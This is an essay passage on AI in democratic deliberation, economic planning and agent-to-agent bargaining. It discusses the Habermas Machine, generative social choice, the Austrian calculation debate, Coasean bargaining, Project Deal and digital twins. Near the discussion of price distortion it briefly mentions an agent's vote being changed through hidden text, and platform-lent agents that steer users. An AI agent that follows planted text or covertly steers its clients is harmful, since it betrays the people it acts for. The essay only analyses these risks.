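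AI is closer to casting real votes in company meetings. According to Hall, JPMorgan is reportedly replacing the outside firms that advise it on shareholder votes with an AI system called Proxy IQ, which would cover $7 trillion of clients' assets. Someone would still have to choose the principles it applies, so the system looks more like an automated version of those firms than a personal delegate for each client.

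### Drafting statements for people to judge

AI can also help to write the options and leave the choice to people. One attraction is speed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public helped to produce a widely praised system, but the process took 20 years.

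The best-known tool of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group, usually five people, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank again.

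To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements for the other five. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and the promise of a bonus, but they were not professionals, so the machine did only modestly better than amateurs. The results about the procedure are more useful. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The team found similar effects in an online citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the UK population, which had 200 participants, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*.

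The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. That is a fault if a statement should reflect only how many people hold each opinion. It could be an advantage, though, because people who care more probably write more forceful criticisms. The guesthouse owner, whom the ballot counted as one vote in three, might have got more of what she needed from a revised statement.

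The experiments tested AI as an aid to people, who wrote the opinions, ranked the statements and had the final say. But the machine had already used predicted votes to eliminate most of the drafts. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the result. So the machine works largely because it predicts votes well. Those predictions also give it some of the agenda-setting power that worried Collins, because people never see a draft it wrongly predicts they will dislike.

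One statement cannot represent a deeply divided group. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore produce a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts with a fixed set of options. In the Brexit referendum, for example, voters could choose only to stay in the European Union or leave it. In the paper's method, a language model can propose any statement and predicts how well each one would represent each person.

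The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose it assigns five statements to 100 people, with 20 people to each statement. Any group of at least 20 people is then large enough to deserve a statement. If everyone in such a group would rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, say 8 out of 10, at least one of them will be assigned a statement that he or she rates at 8 or higher.

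To achieve this, the model looks for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest receive it and leave the pool, and the model repeats the search among those who remain. The guarantee holds because all 20 members of our group stay in the pool until the first of them receives a statement. Until then, at least one available statement has 20 ratings of 8 or more. The statement that member receives must do at least as well, so everyone who receives it, including that member, rates it 8 or higher.

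This is a minimum standard. It does not cover a like-minded group of 19, and in a group of 20 it can be met by satisfying one person. It also assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove a version that allows for errors. As the model gets worse, a group has to be larger, or its members more badly served, before the guarantee protects it. They also let statements vary in length within a limit on the total, so if nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, the nine get 90% of the words.

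Fish and colleagues tried the original method on abortion policy. They condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, then recruited another 100 residents and matched each to one statement. Of this second group, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, and because the second group had not supplied the opinions, the statements evidently suited more people than those they were drawn from. But a law has to decide between the two sides of the abortion debate, even if a summary can include both. The trial tested a way to inform that decision without replacing a vote.

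Governments have already used a simpler version of these methods. On the website Polis, participants themselves write short statements about a policy and cast every vote on one another's statements. Software then picks out a set of statements that represents the main points of view. Boehmer and colleagues note that Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in making national policy, and that the United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding.

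## The case that market prices cannot be replaced

Planners of an economy must work out what goods would cost to make, which the trials of AI in politics never required. Economists of the Austrian school, a tradition that began in Vienna, hold that planners cannot learn this from any amount of data about people's wants. The school's main figures in this dispute are Mises, Hayek and Israel Kirzner, a later economist at New York University.

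The case that market prices cannot be replaced includes at least three arguments, which people often read as one. They concern comparing costs, creating new facts and noticing opportunities. Kirzner found in *The Economic Calculation Debate* (1988) that Mises's 1920 essay did not yet present the market as a process of discovery. Mises and Hayek spelled out that idea only around 1940, after Lange and others had answered the original argument. The three are worth separating because an advocate of planning may assume unlimited computing power or perfect knowledge of what consumers want, and these assumptions don't weaken all three equally.

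### Choosing between ways of making the same thing

Mises asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would reduce the resources needed to transport some goods, but building it would take labour, iron, coal and machines. The state would have to add up the resources used, compare them with the resources saved, and do the same for every other possible route. This requires a common unit, which Mises thought only trade could provide.

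Boettke and colleagues argue that when the means of production are not privately owned, nobody trades them, so they have no prices that reflect their scarcity.

This argument holds even if planners know exactly what consumers want. Mises allowed that a socialist administration "may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed", but said it also had to know what the means of production were worth. A preference model for every citizen might show how much people would value cheaper coal, but not whether the steel for the rails should have been used for ploughs instead.

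He also denied that state firms could create the missing prices by trading with one another. He argued that when a coal syndicate supplies an iron syndicate, a price can form only if each owns its means of production, in which case the economy is no longer socialist.

But Mises conceded that planners could value a machine by working out how much less well they would satisfy people's needs without it. He objected only that, without money prices, they could not express this value in a uniform unit. Shadow prices provide such a unit, as in the bread-and-shirts economy. So planners could get comparable values for capital goods without trade, provided that they know the available techniques and can put numbers on their goals.

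Joseph Salerno, who wrote a postscript to Mises's essay, thinks even this knowledge would not be enough. He argues that a single mind with complete information about resources, techniques and everyone's wants still could not find the best plan, or even recognise a ruinous one, because resources can be combined in too many ways. This argument depends on limits to computing power, since a computer without limits could compare every plan that the data allow. According to Boettke and colleagues, Duncan Foley, a critic of Mises, replied that electronic computers can handle problems of this size in practice.

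The part of Mises's argument that remains is about data, since somebody has to keep the planners' list of techniques up to date. Mises accepted that an unchanging economy could manage without calculation by carrying on as the market had left it. But he thought such an economy was impossible, and that socialism would itself upset the inherited pattern, because more equal incomes would change what people bought.

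In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) base their case against planning by AI mainly on change, and they regard such planning as a repeat of Lange's proposal. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, they write that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and static conditions has solved the problem "by hypothesis". That criticism is fair to the bread-and-shirts example, which takes its techniques as given, but less fair to a system that would keep collecting data. In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood reply to Boettke and Candela that advances in technology do affect whether planning is feasible. Whether they are right depends largely on how an economy acquires new facts.

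### Facts that appear only when somebody tries

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (a translation of a 1968 lecture), Hayek (2002) argues that the purpose of competition is to uncover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including which things are worth producing at all. He compares it to a race, which nobody would hold if they knew who was going to win. If planners knew everything that economic theory treats as data, he says, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to it.

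Suppose a workshop thinks a thin ceramic panel might warm a person as well as its current heater warms a room. Nobody knows how many panels will crack in the kiln. A nearby tile factory could perhaps fire them at night, but its owner has never considered what she would charge. The workshop learns both things by making some panels and asking her for a quote. If the panels crack, its rivals also learn from the failure.

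Unlimited computing power would not supply these facts, because a calculation needs data to start from. Neither would perfect knowledge of consumers' wants, because the facts are about kilns and costs. The discovery argument therefore holds even if both are assumed.

A planner can also make discoveries by running experiments. It could pay for the panel trials or commission five rival designs, and AI could propose the designs and simulate some of the firings. Hayek's reasoning requires people to try things with unpredictable results, but those people don't have to be private owners.

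The harder task is judging the results. A trial may show that the panel saves copper but uses a night of kiln time. Whether that is an improvement depends on what copper and kiln time would be worth elsewhere, so the planner has to score each experiment at shadow prices, which other experiments keep changing. The planner must also decide which experiments to run. It naturally backs ideas that its estimates favour, but the most informative experiment may be one they rate as hopeless. In a market, an inventor refused by nine investors can go to a tenth. A sensible planner would set money aside for ideas it disliked, but it would still choose who got it.

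Hayek conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if somebody could put all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire into one computer. He thought this comparison was unfair to markets because nobody knew how to do that, and he wanted to judge markets against methods that were available. AI has changed which methods are available, so his own standard requires a new comparison.

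Hayek pointed out that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers unknown facts, because the person measuring would have to know them already. One can only compare whole societies, and he thought the historical record strongly favored competition. That record is good evidence against the planned economies that existed. It is much weaker evidence that no planner could ever do as well as a market, because those countries also differed from their rivals in politics and starting wealth, and none of them had AI.

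### A planner that learns from trade

Sandbu suggested that AI could gather prices from vast numbers of transactions and use them to infer what people want and what firms can make. Craig Pirrong, who writes the blog Streetwise Professor, replies that if AI is allocating the resources, "those transactions will never occur", so the planner would lose the data it relies on.

How much this matters depends on which markets close. Lange, Cockshott and Cottrell, and McAllester would all keep shops open, so there would still be records of what consumers buy. But trade in steel, machines and whole companies would end. The planner would still have physical records of stocks, orders and machine hours, and could keep them up to date. That answers Pirrong's other complaint, that AI is limited to the history in its training data.

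*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026), a preprint on foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data), specifies that such records leave out *opportunity costs*, the value of the best alternative somebody had to give up. A sensor can show that a kiln ran for 900 hours, but not what a workshop that was refused the kiln would have paid for one night. According to the preprint, only competitive bidding reveals this.

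A planner can calculate opportunity costs without market prices, as shadow prices derived from the plan, but the calculation covers only the uses on the planner's list. Suppose a potter realises that a kiln could also recycle broken glass. In a market, she can bid for a night's use of it without first persuading anyone to add glass recycling to the list, and her bid affects the price everyone else faces.

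*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* also analyses 127 firms built around AI between 2022 and 2024. It finds that a firm's dependence on its model provider and how often it changed direction helped predict whether it survived in the market. The analysis has no planned alternative for comparison, so it can't show that a planner would have chosen worse.

Pirrong's objection becomes stronger the longer a planner is in charge. A planner that took over today would start with excellent estimates because markets had just produced them, but its knowledge of what unsuccessful bidders would have paid for steel would come from older and older bids. Mises similarly expected the memory of market methods to delay collapse for a while. He also observed that publicly owned firms improved partly by copying private ones. A single planned country could likewise consult prices abroad, so its success would not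 show that the whole world could be planned.

### Noticing what nobody was looking for

Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, was interested in ignorance of which people are unaware. Someone who knows he lacks a fact can plan a search for it, but a search can also rest on a mistake he doesn't suspect. Kirzner's example is a man looking for somebody's telephone number. The number may already be on the list beside his telephone, or the person may be in the same room or be the wrong person to speak to. Searching more efficiently won't correct these mistakes. Kirzner argued that a central planner is in a worse position because the missing facts are scattered among millions of people, and knowing that there are gaps doesn't help the planner locate them.

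People can also have all the facts and fail to use them. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* retells Kirzner's story of a mother with a teething child. She pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a colourful toy, then sees that it is marbles in a clear plastic container. She could have made one from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. Kirzner calls the ability she lacked *alertness*. In his account, profit attracts it, because someone who notices that a toy costing one dollar to make sells for five can earn the four-dollar difference.

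This theory requires some prices to be wrong, because correct prices would leave no such profits to notice, while Mises's railway calculation works only if prices are roughly right. Both can hold only if people notice and correct errors fairly quickly. Kirzner believed that they do, but admitted that very little is known about how profit opportunities attract attention.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had attended classes with both Hayek and Mises, pressed this weakness in a comment published with Kirzner's paper. His verdict was "not proven". The theorems showing that competitive markets are efficient apply when supply and demand already balance, and later research had found cases in which even competitive markets do not move towards that balance. Hurwicz added that everyone, including planners and firms, has to decide with incomplete information and can use well-developed theories of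 search and decision to do so.

Unlimited computing power would undermine much of the alertness argument. A computer with data on the contents of the kitchen and what soothes babies could test every combination and would find the marbles. It still could not use a fact that nobody had recorded, or detect a false claim that all its data supported. Perfect knowledge of wants would undermine less of the argument, because knowing that the mother wanted a quiet child would not reveal that a jar of marbles would quiet the child.

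Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that abolishing markets eliminates entrepreneurs, and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate them. The claim about AI seems weaker, since software can also look for neglected opportunities. The more serious question is whether a person or machine could act on a hunch that the planner did not share.

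In the bread-and-shirts economy, suppose again that the planner's models estimate the value of a batch of bread at 3 when people value it at 5. At the plan's shadow prices, the labour and machine time for a batch then cost 3. If those were market prices, a baker who suspected the mistake could hire both for 3 and sell the bread for 5. Other bakers would copy her, and their bids would push up the price of machine time. Under a plan with no consumer prices, she could only report the mistake to the planner, and she would earn nothing for being right unless the planner agreed.

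### Betting one's own capital

The baker would also lose her own money if she were wrong. Cosmos Institute contrasts this kind of risk with that taken by a society that dismantles its price system and can't easily restore it. Private losses also determine who has the money to make the next bet. Suppose people with good judgement start with half of an economy's capital and earn 10% a year, while people with poor judgement start with the other half and lose 10% a year. After ten years the first group owns 88% of the remaining capital, without a committee having to identify its members.

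Real markets are an imperfect way to select whose judgment directs resources, because they also reward luck and inheritance. But even faster computers and complete knowledge of what people want now would not make this selection pointless. As long as the future is uncertain, people will disagree about which project is best, and somebody will have to decide whose judgment to follow when allocating resources.

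A planner could imitate the process by giving budgets to many managers, or many AI agents, and increasing the budgets of those who did well. Mises thought that paying public managers by results would fail, because the managers who made private companies succeed owned shares, or hoped to, and could pass their position to their heirs. This objection may not apply to AI agents, which have no heirs and whose budgets a planner could cut as readily as a market bankrupts a firm. But the planner would need an independent way to score them. If it measured success at its own shadow prices, an agent that bet against those prices would appear to be failing even when it was right. Sales to consumers would provide an independent score, which is a strong reason for a planned economy to keep them.

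Existing capitalism does not always fit the Austrian description either. Jayadev and Mason (2026), in *Green Energy, AI, and Planning*, point out that two of the largest current investment booms have far outpaced profits. China has kept expanding solar-panel production despite collapsing prices, with the public sector directing the money. In the United States, a small number of technology executives and venture capitalists have invested heavily in AI based on their own vision of the future. Jayadev and Mason conclude that "finance is planning". They cite the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who compared a loan to an entrepreneur with an order from the central bureau of a socialist state, since each gives somebody command over labour and materials.

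This is a good answer to anyone who thinks investors can learn what to build from current prices, and it supports Lange's view that those prices are a poor guide to the long term. It is a weaker objection to Kirzner, who expects entrepreneurs to act before the evidence is available. The investors also buy their chips and electricity at market prices, so they bear some of the cost of taking these resources from other uses. But the discovery argument relies on many people making different bets, and selection relies on those people bearing their own losses. When a few financiers make similar bets with other people's savings, a market has less of either advantage over a planner.

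Companies also plan internally. Kirzner described each firm as an island of central planning, and expected firms to grow until the knowledge they lost by centralising outweighed the gains from coordination. If AI makes central coordination easier, firms that use it well should be able to grow larger and still undersell smaller rivals. Economists could observe this without abolishing any market. Hurwicz warned in his comment against reading too much into such growth, because firms also merge to gain monopoly power.

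## The case for keeping markets and elections and giving them richer information

AI may make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, but it may also make it cheaper to trade outside one. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* compared the two approaches in a small experiment. In one version, a leading AI model delegated parts of the work to other models, and in another, the models bid for it. Delegation cost four times as much as bidding and produced worse results. This proves little about whole economies, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable AI would make prices unnecessary.

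Advocates of a middle position want to keep bids, contracts and ballots and use preference models to improve them. People would still pay prices and count votes, but sellers and councils would learn much more about why people paid or voted as they did. Much of this work starts from an idea of the economist Ronald Coase.

### Bargains that cost too much to make

Suppose a lorry driver saves 8 by cutting through a residential street, and her fumes do harm worth 12 to a family whose child has asthma. If the family has a right to clean air, the driver would have to pay at least 12 to pass, so she takes the longer road. If the driver has a right to use the street, the family can pay her between 8 and 12 to take the longer road, which leaves both better off. A second lorry, which would save 20, uses the street in either case, so the law determines who pays but not which lorries pass.

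Under *Coase's theorem*, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes it, private bargaining can reach the best joint outcome without government intervention if property rights are well defined and transaction costs are low enough. *Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. If 300 lorries a day might use a street with 40 households, there are 12,000 possible deals a day over very small sums, and nobody makes them. Instead, the council bans all lorries or lets them all through, and either rule is wrong for some lorries.

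In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI delegates could make such deals for almost nothing. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his example, the family's delegate sets a high price for diesel lorries because of the asthma. The lorry's agent compares the total charge for the street with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the residents' agents drop their prices to zero or pay her to come through. Parson's Pigovian Max would also charge the lorry, but it would have to make its own estimate of the harm, whereas Krier wants the affected people to set the price through their agents.

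Krier's proposal still relies on the state. Courts would enforce the payments, and the law would forbid some things at any price, such as releasing a pathogen. Democratic politics would decide who initially holds each right, starting from existing law. In Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a 2026 podcast, he suggests keeping an 11 p.m. noise curfew but letting people bargain around it. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet would pay the party's host, and after 11 the host would pay the neighbour. He concedes that cheap negotiation at scale is "a big assumption".

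Even free negotiation may fail when many people share a benefit. Suppose the lorry has the right to pass, and the harm of 12 is spread evenly over the 40 households, at 0.30 each. Together they would gain by paying the driver 8, but each household would do best if the other 39 paid. A loyal delegate therefore has a reason to claim that its household doesn't mind the fumes. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, Coase accepted that private bargaining fails in large groups. The paper finds a similar problem among firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm's layoffs reduce what people can spend at the other firms, but each firm still gains by automating more than would be best for the group.

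### Holdouts and community decisions

The opposite problem arises when everyone has a right to refuse. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every nearby homeowner to put up an ugly building, which means any one of them could demand a very large payment.

Krier's first safeguard is a bargaining club. The owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, software turns these figures into a single offer, and everyone receives the same *clearing price* if the developer agrees. Krier argues that an owner who exaggerates risks losing the deal and gains nothing. That depends on how the software sets the price, which he doesn't specify. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 12 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 120 in total. The lowest common price that satisfies all three is 30. The second owner gains nothing by entering 20 instead of 12. But if any of the three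 enters 40, the price rises to 40 and the developer still agrees, because the total is 120. Under this rule, an owner who guesses the developer's limit correctly can gain by exaggerating enough to raise the common price.

The second safeguard is a tax on the value that people claim, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who says her property is worth $10 million in order to block the building would owe $100,000 a year at a 1% tax rate, so bluffing soon becomes expensive. Unfortunately, a pensioner who really would hate the building that much owes the same tax.

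Krier would also make owners who block a project compensate the people who would have benefited, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Those people rarely know what they are losing, so AI agents would estimate the loss for them. Making owners pay to block a project would change the bargaining and also take away part of their right to refuse.

For some community decisions, such as those about the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes a separate mode in which everyone's agent has equal weight, regardless of wealth. But the developer's building would also change a neighbourhood's character, and he treats that as a question of price. Somebody has to choose the mode before the bargaining starts, and where a few residents are much richer than the rest, that choice may determine the result.

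The essay goes a long way towards replacing voting, since it imagines agents that deliberate for citizens continuously between elections. Krier is more cautious in the podcast, warning that agents that inferred everything would remove the participation democracy needs. He would like an agent to notice that the council is planning a road on a route he often uses, and ask whether he wants to comment. That would give the council information it now lacks and leave the decision with councillors whom residents can vote out.

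### Paying suppliers for results

A large company may have no reason to bargain with one shopper's agent, however little the negotiation costs. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* observes that Google has no incentive to manage a billion kinds of contract worth $20 each. Klingefjord and Edelman propose AI intermediaries that would pool many consumers, negotiate one big contract for them and pay the supplier according to how much the consumers benefit.

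A few industries already tie payment to results. Some airlines pay for maintenance according to whether their aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay hospitals according to patients' health. These contracts require a benefit that is easy to quantify and inexpensive to verify, and two sides with roughly equal information. The institute thinks AI can extend them to less tangible benefits by interviewing people.

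Its main example is car repair. The intermediary asks owners whether they care more about durability or looks, groups similar customers and invites garages to bid. Each bid has a floor and a ceiling, and the results determine where the payment falls between them. Suppose one garage asks for 200 if a repair fails within two years and 400 if it lasts, while another asks for 280 and 320. The first garage's terms earn more only if over half of its repairs last, so a wide range is a sign that a garage is confident in its work. Insurance or a loan would support the garages while they waited for the results.

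The obvious objection is that somebody must define benefit. It is easy to check whether a car still runs, but the institute also wants to pay the makers of AI assistants for their users' flourishing. A man who talks to an assistant every evening may find it comforting, while his sister thinks it isolates him. Once the intermediary picks a measure, suppliers will try to score well on it, if necessary by bribing customers for good reviews.

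The institute answers that buyers would define the benefit themselves and could choose among competing non-profit intermediaries with audited methods. This answer is convincing for car repair, but less convincing for the suggestion that an intermediary could organise the market for computing power around "a basket of pro-social causes", because the buyers may not share those causes.

A reader of the proposal added that results often depend on the customer, since a gym can't make its members turn up. Pooling would average out some of that bad luck, but it would also give gyms a reason to reject people who look unlikely to exercise. The institute chose a hard case for its first trial, announcing that it would match 200 people with social events and outings and route payments to the organisers.

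### Using designs that need more information

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, survey how markets might change if AI agents sharply reduced transaction costs. The idea has spread quickly. Obadia (2026) makes it the basis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents cooperate when they can write their own contracts.

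Shahidi and colleagues think the most important change may be that markets could adopt designs that now require too much information. One is *deferred acceptance*, a method for matching people with jobs. Applicants approach their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then try their next choice, and an employer can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives. When the process stops, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. But everyone may have to rank thousands of options, which few people would do by hand. An AI agent could produce the ranking from a conversation and past choices. It might also notice that a house-hunter keeps favouring homes near parks, and ask her whether green space matters more than she had realised.

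Rankings of this kind have to be very accurate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which imperfect AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, people do worse by letting their clones search an infinite population than by meeting two others in person. That suggests starting with choices that depend on fewer characteristics. Shahidi and colleagues note that a home seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

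Lowering transaction costs can also destroy information. A tailored job application used to show interest because it took an evening to write. Now that AI can write hundreds, employers struggle to tell who wants the job. A reader of Krier's Cosmos Institute essay similarly objected that some frictions are useful signals. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore a cost, for example by charging for each post, so the best transaction cost is sometimes above zero. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted. They leave open how agents will affect welfare overall.

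### Poorer bidders and weaker agents

In the lorry example, the driver took the longer road no matter who held the right. But if the driver has the right to pass and the family is too poor to spare more than 5, the lorry uses the street, although the child's asthma is just as bad. Krier accepts that wealth affects the result. He suggests vouchers for AI agents, equal votes on some questions, and instant coalitions, such as 10,000 residents naming a joint price for a factory's pollution.

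A voucher gives people a negotiator but no money to negotiate with. Even with a perfect delegate, Cleo, the pensioner in the cold flat, could still pay only 4 for a heater. Krier also mentions giving everyone a basic allocation of "agent wealth" to spend as they like. That would help Cleo if it were large enough and she could spend it on heaters, but through redistribution rather than better bargaining.

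People with better agents may also get better deals. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees after interviewing each for less than ten minutes. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a large difference when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

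The participants hardly noticed this, rating deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. This is a problem for Krier's expectation that users will abandon bad agents and competition will drive them out. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users of weaker agents can lose significant sums to stronger ones.

Krier replies that the advantage of better models should shrink, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. This is doubtful, because a negotiator's success depends on how good the other side's negotiator is. Krier also argues that people with weak agents are still better off than people with none, which is plausible for Project Deal, where people were getting rid of things they didn't want.

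### How prices could come apart from wants

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but misjudged what he needed. Hadfield and Koh consider what happens to prices when many agents act on slightly wrong accounts of what people want.

Suppose 1,000 people have values for a heater spread evenly between 0 and 10, and there are 400 heaters. The price settles at 6, because 400 people value a heater at more than that. Now suppose everyone shops through a delegate, and half the delegates, at random, overestimate their client's value by 1 while the other half underestimate it by 1. About 50 people who value a heater at between 5 and 6 now buy one, and about 50 who value it at between 6 and 7 go without. These are real losses, but demand at a price of 6 is still 400 heaters, so the price stays the same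 and remains a good guide for the workshops that make them.

Suppose instead that every delegate overestimates by 2, perhaps because they all run on a model trained on years of heater advertising. They bid the price up to 8. The same 400 people get the heaters, but 200 of them pay more than a heater is worth to them. A workshop that can make another heater for 7 now has a reason to, although the next customer values it at just under 6. Labour and copper go into heaters when people would rather have had something else. A woman who does her own shopping and values a heater at 7 also goes without, because other people's delegates have pushed the price above that.

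Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that would rule out this distortion of prices. The market must be large enough that each consumer barely affects the price, and the agents' mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. Many markets meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet because a few companies supply the models behind most agents. Agents could also share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or an outsider could manipulate them, as Hall did when he used hidden text to change his own agent's vote.

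Platforms have a motive to introduce such a bias. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The lent agents may work better on the platform's site, but they can steer people towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Microsoft's *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place* warns that the default path favours established platforms, which have an incentive to keep control.

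Random mistakes do not always cancel out. If only 10 people in 1,000 want a product, AI delegates can wrongly buy it for 990 people but wrongly refuse it for only 10. Niche goods could therefore look more popular than they are, even if no model is biased.

Biased delegates bring into a market the same kind of error that the planners made when they misjudged the value of bread. A society could therefore keep its markets and still lose some of the information for which Mises and Hayek valued them. An entrepreneur could profit by selling a more accurate delegate, but only if customers could recognise that it was more accurate. The participants in Project Deal mostly could not tell a good negotiator from a weaker one.

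Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, frames the problem using the first welfare theorem, the standard mathematical argument for markets. Under strict conditions, including a market for everything that matters, the theorem shows that competitive trade reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. It assumes that the person who chooses is the person whose welfare counts. But a delegate pursues its own objective, so a market that perfectly satisfies delegates may still serve their clients poorly. Perrier recovers a version of the theorem by requiring the client's budget to include the cost of this mismatch, with institutions to handle verification and liability.

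The gap between what AI agents choose and what consumers want does not always leave consumers worse off. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' distorted choices lower prices by enough to outweigh the mistakes. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform where an AI shopper can raise consumers' total gains even though the prices of both products rise. Some consumers still lose, including those who keep buying the same product at the higher price.

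Hadfield and Koh treat how agents fill gaps in their instructions, and when they should stop to consult the client, as design choices. Anthropic's agents could not consult anyone once trading began, and a single question would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard.

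## How accurately AI can infer what people want

Anthropic's agents had information about their clients only from interviews of less than ten minutes. Other researchers have given models hours of material about a person, then compared the models' predictions with that person's answers or choices. In this research, a *digital twin* is a model whose task is to respond as one particular person would.

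A twin can score well on accuracy and still be useless for deciding who gets what. In the heater example, Ada would pay 10, Ben 7 and Cleo 4. A model that guesses 7 for everybody gets the average right, with a mean error of 2. On a scale from 0 to 10, researchers would usually report that as 80% accuracy. But the shopkeeper can't use these guesses to decide which two people should get the heaters.

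A planner setting a production target mainly needs the right totals, so mistakes about Ada and Cleo can cancel out. But the planner must also know how widely people's values vary, because a guess of 7 for everybody implies that three people would buy at a price of 5, when only two would. Matching people with jobs or homes requires knowing how each person differs from the others. A voting delegate has the hardest task, because it must predict how one person would decide on a proposal she has never seen, which may not resemble anything in her records.

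### Why researchers divide by people's own consistency

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview about 1,000 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the early version of this work found that the model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

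People don't always answer a question the same way twice, because they may misread it or have no settled view. A model shouldn't be penalized for missing an answer that the person wouldn't repeat, so researchers divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats her answers. Park and colleagues have since run the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The test covers 150 questions and 1,052 participants, who repeated 79.5% of their answers.

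| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, sex, politics and other demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A score of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone can score 75% by always giving the most common answer. The best twins still made substantial progress, closing about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

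A score of 100% would not mean perfect prediction. Suppose someone answers at random, picking "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Two of her answers to the same question will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time and so score 118% (80/68).

Information about the person mattered more than the power of the model. A much smaller open model, given the interviews and surveys, got 69.0% of answers right, well ahead of Opus given only demographics. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript. They had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but people still happened to mention the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, the model had grounds to infer the answer. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at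 work.

### Good averages and weak individuals

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices, which took them an average of 2.42 hours to complete. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again.

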